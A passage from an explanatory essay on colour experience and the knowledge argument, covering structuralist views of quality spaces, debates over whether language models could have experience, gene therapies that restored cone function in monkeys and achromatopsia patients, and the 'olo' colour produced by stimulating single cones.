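Structuralists about experience, as Fleming and Shea describe them, hold that an experience is of the type it is because of how it relates to other experiences. On this view, red looks as it does because it is close to orange, far from green, and so on for every other colour. If two people's experiences had exactly the same relations, the experiences could not differ in quality. In the symmetrical example, Ann and Ben would therefore have the same experiences, and the difference described in the table would not exist.

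This view fits the fact that people struggle to describe red except by comparing it with other colours. But according to the psychologist Hakwan Lau, it also implies that a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience the flash as any particular colour. Critics can reply that the flash would look some way to the creature, even with nothing to compare it to. They can add that relations need something to relate, and that a map of the distances between qualities does not show what the qualities are like.

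Structuralists also need the relations to hold between experiences. Four dots at the corners of a square on paper have the same distances as the four hues, but the dots are not experiences. The structure can therefore settle what an experience is like only if there is an experience. A match between GPT-4's map and a human one would then be evidence about how colours would look to GPT-4 if it saw them, but not evidence that it sees them.

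Fleming and Shea distinguish two claims about how a quality space contributes to experience. The modest claim is that people experience the relations between the colours they are seeing now, such as those of a tomato and the leaf beside it. The stronger claim is that the whole space, including colours not in view, affects how the tomato looks. They compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows the user's position relative to every other place on the screen.

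Researchers could test the stronger claim by changing the part of the brain's network that represents other colours, then recreating the activity that normally goes with red. If the whole space matters, red should look different even though this activity is the same. Some related evidence comes from vision, though not from colour. Training that aimed to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field also changed how far apart other, untrained points seemed. But the training may have caused this by altering activity at those points, so the result does not settle whether the whole space matters.

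Research on quality spaces does not depend on structuralism. Even if qualities are more than their relations, a brain area where similar-looking colours produce similar activity is a better candidate for colour experience than one where they do not. Fleming and Shea use this reasoning to favour V4 over V1. Researchers can assume that people have experiences and ask which brain activity goes with them, but they cannot assume that a language model has any.

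### Claims about machine experience

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a report that lists indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. One indicator is sparse and smooth coding that generates a quality space. Coding is sparse if only a few units are active at a time, and smooth if small changes in what the system detects produce small changes in activity. A system might satisfy this indicator for colour but few of the others.

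The indicator is related to Lau's theory that a signal becomes conscious when the brain classes it as a sign of something real rather than as noise or imagination. On this theory, the quality space determines what the experience is like but not whether there is one, so even for someone who accepts the theory, a human-like colour space would be only part of the evidence.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that no computation is enough for experience. Their example is an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". They infer that what a system computes depends on how an observer describes it, whereas whether it has experiences does not. In their view, experience depends on living processes such as metabolism, through which an organism maintains itself.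 They allow that an artificial system could have experiences if it had the right physical organisation.

Ryota Kanai replies that the voltages affect one another in the same way whatever anyone calls them, so a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker. Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" is still an abstract category, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But metabolism is also a category, one that includes both yeast and whales despite large differences in their chemistry. If needing a category counts against Kanai's view, it seems to count against theirs as well.

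They also criticise people who infer experience from conversation. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins, after long exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are." The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that Dawkins was confusing intelligence with consciousness, since a model can produce fluent language without experiencing anything. This objection also applies to fluent answers about colour.

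Bishop and Nasuto think Mary's story supports their view. In her room, they say, Mary has a perfect map of colour vision, but having a map of a place is different from being there. Similarly, a computer that simulates a storm makes nobody wet, and a computer that simulates colour vision does not necessarily see. Jackson later accepted the ability reply, though Bishop and Nasuto say he adopted the phenomenal-concept reply, which they find appealing.

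Mary's story is weak support for their view. Her lectures cover metabolism as thoroughly as computation, and she still does not know what red looks like. If that showed that computation is not enough for experience, it would show the same about metabolism. Mary also differs from a computer running a simulation, because she knows a description of the process, whereas the computer goes through a process with some of the same structure.

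Whether that is enough depends on what seeing red is. Those who think experience is a kind of computation expect a simulation of seeing red to have the experience, just as a simulated calculator really adds. Bishop and Nasuto expect it to lack the experience, as a simulated storm lacks wetness. Ratings of colour similarity cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can expect a good enough simulation to give the same ratings as a person.

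## People given colours they had never seen, 2009 to the present

Mary and Fred are imaginary, but since 2009 researchers have given working colour receptors to monkeys and people who lacked them, and have shown people with normal eyes a colour that no ordinary light can produce. Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, argued that Mary's story needs repair. A person in a black-and-white room would still see colours in dreams, in afterimages and when she rubbed her eyes. If her ability to see hues had wasted away in the room, she would see none when she left. In Thompson's version, Mary is colour-blind from birth and is given colour vision by an operation while she is unconscious. Some patients have now had roughly this treatment, though without Mary's scientific education.

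### Two colour-blind monkeys

Mancuso, Hauswirth and Li (*Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, 2009) studied squirrel monkeys with two working types of cone instead of three. A harmless virus carried the gene for a missing light-sensitive protein into the monkeys' eyes. According to Science News' *Monkeys get full color vision*, the two monkeys, Sam and Dalton, could tell red spots from green ones as soon as their eyes were making the protein.

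Jay Neitz, one of the researchers, had expected the experiment to fail. People born with cataracts may remain almost blind if surgeons operate too late, because their brains have not developed the necessary connections, and there was no reason to think colour vision would be different. But the monkeys' brains may have needed little rewiring. If some M cones began making the new protein, they would respond differently from neighbours they used to match, and circuits that already compared neighbouring cones would carry new information.

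ScienceAlert describes the result more cautiously. Before treatment the monkeys could find a red disc on a grey background but not a green disc. Afterwards they could find both, but this does not prove that they could tell red from green. Even if they could, they might not have seen a new hue. The added signal might have made the green disc look slightly bluer or yellower than the grey around it, and a red–green colour-blind monkey may already see blue and yellow. Sam and Dalton, like Fred, have an extra type of cone, but they could not describe what they saw.

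### Children with no working cones

People with achromatopsia start with less colour vision than the monkeys did. They have cones, but a faulty gene stops the cones from signalling, so they see with rods, the receptors that other people use mainly in dim light. Daylight dazzles them, and they see the world in blurry greys. About one person in 30,000 has the condition. It is inherited, unlike cerebral achromatopsia, which results from brain damage.

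In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, Farahbakhsh, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied four children aged 10 to 15 who had received a working copy of the gene in one eye. To separate new cone signals from the old rod signals, they used pairs of colours that produced the same rod response but different responses in L and M cones. A square of one colour on a background of the other should therefore be invisible to someone who has only rods. Participants had to say whether the square was left of, right of, above or below the centre. Untreated patients could only guess, while people with normal sight found the square easily. When retested 6 to 14 months after treatment, two of the four children did as well as people with normal sight, but only with the treated eye.

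Brain scans gave matching results. Each early visual area contains a map of the visual field, so a healthy brain should produce roughly the same map whether the picture stimulates rods or cones. Farahbakhsh and colleagues measured how well the two maps agreed in V1, V2 and V3. In people with normal sight, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.89.

| Child | Before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
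| 1 | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The two children whose maps came to agree were the two who could find the square. It is unclear why the treatment worked better for them, since they were not younger than the others, did not have sharper sight beforehand and had not had longer to recover. The results are good evidence that cone signals can reach the cortex and guide behaviour after ten years or more without them. But a child could have found the square because it looked lighter or darker than the background, without seeing any hue.

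*Neuroplasticity in a human rod-only visual system receiving cone rescuing gene therapy* (Maimon-Mor, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven patients treated between the ages of 8 and 16. Most gained cone signals in the visual cortex, and all who did could detect patterns that only cones can distinguish. The researchers then gave two patients several tests of colour vision. Although both had received the same treatment, they differed in how much they had recovered and in what they experienced.

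Results from the wider trials are modest. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reports that 6 of the 23 participants in one trial showed some improvement in colour vision, although 21 gave more positive answers to questionnaires about how their sight affected their lives. A later review, *Current clinical applications of AAV-mediated gene therapy*, concludes that this trial found no consistent benefit.

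### A red that glowed

The most detailed evidence about how colours look after treatment comes from Israel. DeMarco reports in *Restoring color vision with gene therapy* that a patient whose sight had not seemed to improve sent the neuroscientist Ayelet McKyton a photograph of a bedspread with red flowers. "Wow, this looks glowing," the patient wrote. "Can you tell me what color it is?" Another patient told McKyton that red seemed to be on a different level from the rest of the screen, "like a different dimension".

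Standard clinical tests had found no colour vision in these patients, so McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues designed tests around what the patients said (*Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia*, 2023). They compared the treated eye with the untreated eye in three adults and a seven-year-old.

The first test measured how light different colours looked. Rods respond weakly to long wavelengths, so a red that looks bright to most people can look almost black to someone with only rods. The researchers expected red to look lighter through the treated eye. It did for the child but not for the three adults. The child's judgements of other colours also moved closer to normal.

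In the second test, patients looked for a coloured stripe among grey stripes of various intensities, so the coloured stripe did not stand out as the lightest or darkest. All four patients could find a red stripe with the treated eye but not with the untreated eye. Two could detect only red, one could detect red and yellow, and one adult could detect red, yellow and cyan. The child, whose lightness judgements had improved most, detected fewer colours than that adult.

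In the third test, the patients searched for a red circle among grey ones. People with normal colour vision spot the red circle at once, however many grey ones there are. Someone who has to check the circles one by one takes longer as the number grows. The patients were slow, and adding circles made them slower, so red did not catch their attention as it does other people's.

None of these tests required telling one colour from another, and McKyton told DeMarco that the team did not yet know whether the patients could do that. The patients might be able to find the red stripe without comparing different types of cone. Suppose that every grey stripe produces equal signals in rods and cones, such as 0.2 in both for a dark grey and 0.5 in both for a light one, while the red stripe produces 0.2 in rods and 0.5 in cones. The red stripe would match the dark grey one if only rods worked, but with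 cones as well it would be the only stripe whose two signals differ. A visual system that registered this difference could detect red without having any signal that distinguished red from other hues.

According to the researchers, quoted in ScienceAlert, the adults often said they had "no appropriate words" for red, and when pressed they said that it glowed differently, shone, or appeared on a different plane from the background. This is hard to classify as either seeing red or not seeing it. The patient with the bedspread noticed a new quality and then had to ask which colour it belonged to. She is a little like Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, who has seen blue but does not know that it is the colour of the sky. When McKyton answered that the flowers were red, the patient learned only what other people call that colour. Mary is supposed to learn how red looks to everyone else, but this patient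 probably did not, because red does not usually look like a glow on a separate plane.

Several things could explain why the patients saw so little colour. Rods may interfere with the new cone signals, and patients may have been able to see red because it barely stimulates rods. Bevil Conway, who was not involved in the study, pointed out that cones in people with achromatopsia gradually die, so patients may differ in how many are left to treat. The cortex may also have changed after years without cone signals. Michael Hoffmann's team scanned 17 people with achromatopsia and found no activity in the part of the visual cortex that normally receives signals from the centre of the retina, where there are only cones. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the brain showed little sign of adapting to colour one to three years after treatment.

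Hoffmann suggests treating patients in the first ten years of life, while the visual cortex is still maturing. The seven-year-old's results on the lightness test support this, but they come from one child on one test. McKyton also wants to scan patients while they see the glow, to find out whether it involves the cortical areas that normally respond to colour.

These patients' experience depended on more than having a working cone. This fits the evidence that the brain calculates colour in several stages, which dualists can accept as easily as physicalists can.

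### Whether a glow is a colour

Thompson had similarly asked whether Fred saw an extra colour, as Jackson said, or a shimmer or lustre that other people cannot see. Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that there is no commonly accepted criterion for being a colour, other than being one of our colours.

Thompson distinguished two ways in which someone's colour vision could be better than normal. One is to be more sensitive, and so see finer differences among familiar hues. David Hume imagined a person who had seen every shade of blue except one, and such a person could work out from the shades on either side how the missing one would look. The other way is to have an extra dimension of colour, so that matching any given light takes four adjustable lights instead of three. Fred's vision must be better in the second way, because Jackson said that normal people are to Fred as a red–green colour-blind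 person is to them.

Normal colour space has no room for a new hue, because the hues form a closed circle and everything on it is reddish, yellowish, greenish, bluish or a mixture of two of these. Some philosophers concluded that a new hue is impossible. Thompson replied that it would need a different colour space. He proposed that a new hue must belong to a space that varies in hue, saturation and lightness, and that a series of similar colours must connect it to at least one familiar hue. Fred's colour space would have four dimensions and would contain all the normal colours. If his extra signals worked by opposition, as L minus M does, he would have a pair of opposite new hues. He could also see mixtures of three hues, whereas other people see mixtures of at most two.

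It is doubtful whether the glow that McKyton's patients described meets these conditions. They had only ever seen greys, so they had no familiar hue to connect it to, and nobody has shown that it comes in different hues. A patient who can find both red and yellow stripes may see both as glowing in the same way. If such a patient could tell red from yellow whatever their brightness, and judged orange to be between them, the case for calling what they see colour would be much stronger.

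Thompson thought that this analysis also undermined Jackson's argument about Fred. Jackson seemed to treat Fred's extra colour as a simple quality about which nothing more can be said. Thompson argued that one can make sense of a new hue only by describing how it relates to other colours, and that people who cannot see the hue can still understand much of that description. He admitted that a colour-blind person could know all such relations among normal colours and still seem not to know how red looks, but that person has only present-day science. He replied that complete physical knowledge might include how red looks, since nobody yet knows what such knowledge would contain, as with Hempel's finished physics.

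V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard reported in 2001 on a colour-blind person with synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of perception regularly produces another. Numbers looked coloured to this person, sometimes in colours the person never saw in the world and called "Martian colours". Ramachandran and Hubbard suggested that seeing a number activated colour areas in the cortex directly, without the usual signals from cones. This would fit the electrode study in which a patient saw blue-purple when a current reached a colour area. The Martian colours may have been reds and greens that the person's eyes could not produce, which would make them new only to this person. This is hard to check, because the person could not use any light to show others what the colours looked like.

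### A green outside the normal range

People with normal cones also cannot see some colours, because the sensitivities of the three cone types overlap. Even the green light in the earlier three-light example stimulated L cones as well as M cones, and no ordinary light stimulates M cones alone. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Oz that tries to stimulate M cones alone by aiming light at individual cells.

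Fong and colleagues first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of each participant's retina and identified each cone's type. The participant then stared at a fixed point while the researchers tracked the eye's movements with almost invisible infrared light. They used the map to aim a laser, which delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light per second to the chosen cones. The participant saw a square about half as wide as a thumb at arm's length, slightly to one side of the fixed point. The researchers named the colour seen when only M cones are stimulated "olo".

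They did not achieve pure M stimulation. They estimated that only about a third of the light captured by cones stayed in the cone they had aimed at, and the rest reached its neighbours. A simplified calculation shows why this can still be enough. Suppose a patch has 60 L cones, 30 M cones and 10 short-wave cones, and L and M cones are equally sensitive to the laser. The 30 M cones each receive 1 unit of light and keep a third of it. The other 20 units spread evenly over all 100 cones, adding 0.2 to each. Each M cone then has about 0.53 units and each L cone 0.2, so the M response is more than two and a half times the L response, compared with only 1.25 times for the green light in the earlier example.

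Five participants compared olo with other colours to test whether it was outside the normal range. A square of olo alternated with a square of another colour in the same place, and participants turned dials until the two matched. The strictest comparison was with light of nearly a single wavelength, which gives the most saturated colours that people can normally see. Every participant who made this comparison had to add white to olo before it matched the purest teal.

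Suppose M cones supply a third of the total cone response to white light and half of the total response to the purest teal. If the teal matches a mixture in which olo and white contribute equally to the total response, M cones must supply two thirds of the response to olo, because a third and two thirds average to a half. No normal light in this example reaches two thirds, so the match shows that olo is outside the normal range, however participants describe it.

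In some trials, the researchers deliberately moved each dose about two cones away from its target, and the square took on the laser's natural colour. In another test, participants had to judge the direction of a red line on an olo background. They could do this when the doses reached the right cones but could only guess when the doses were moved. Expectation is therefore unlikely to explain why the participants saw olo, although three of the five had co-written the paper.

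Participants described olo as "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the nearly pure lights of similar hue. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo was only a more saturated green, not a new colour. Both sides can be right, because everyone with normal colour vision has seen blue-green, but probably nobody has seen one this saturated under ordinary conditions. By Thompson's standard, olo is a new colour but not a new hue.

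Olo is therefore a weaker test than Fred's extra colour. Someone familiar with grey, pale teal and vivid teal can imagine continuing the series, much as Hume's person can fill in a missing blue. The participants who helped to write the paper also knew roughly where olo should lie in colour space before they saw it. They could have predicted a very vivid blue-green, but they would have relied on their experience of blue-green, which Mary lacks, as well as their knowledge of cones.

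### Adding a fourth dimension

Fong and colleagues also proposed an experiment that would come much closer to Fred's case. The laser would stimulate some of a person's cones as if they contained a fourth light-sensitive pigment, instead of trying to stimulate one type of cone alone. A computer would work out how strongly that pigment would respond to each part of a picture and adjust the doses of light to match. Two lights that are normally metamers for the participant could then produce different signals. In the same way, the system might give a red–green colour-blind person the signals of a third cone type.

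The monkeys' success gives some reason to think an adult brain could learn to use the extra signals, but the experience of McKyton's patients suggests it might use them only partially. Fong and colleagues point out that the monkey study could not show what the new colour experience was like, whereas a person could describe it. Researchers could also test for a new dimension of colour by checking whether the participant needed four lights to match any other light, and whether a series of similar colours led from a familiar hue to the new one.

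Even a clear success would not settle the knowledge argument. A vision scientist who had studied the experiment thoroughly might still be astonished by the new hue, as Jackson's original argument predicts, but Dennett could correctly reply that the scientist had not known every physical fact. If the scientist instead said that the hue looked just as expected, that would support Churchland's suggestion that someone could learn to imagine a colour before seeing it. The researchers would still have to find out whether the expectation came from physical knowledge alone or from a lifetime of seeing other colours.
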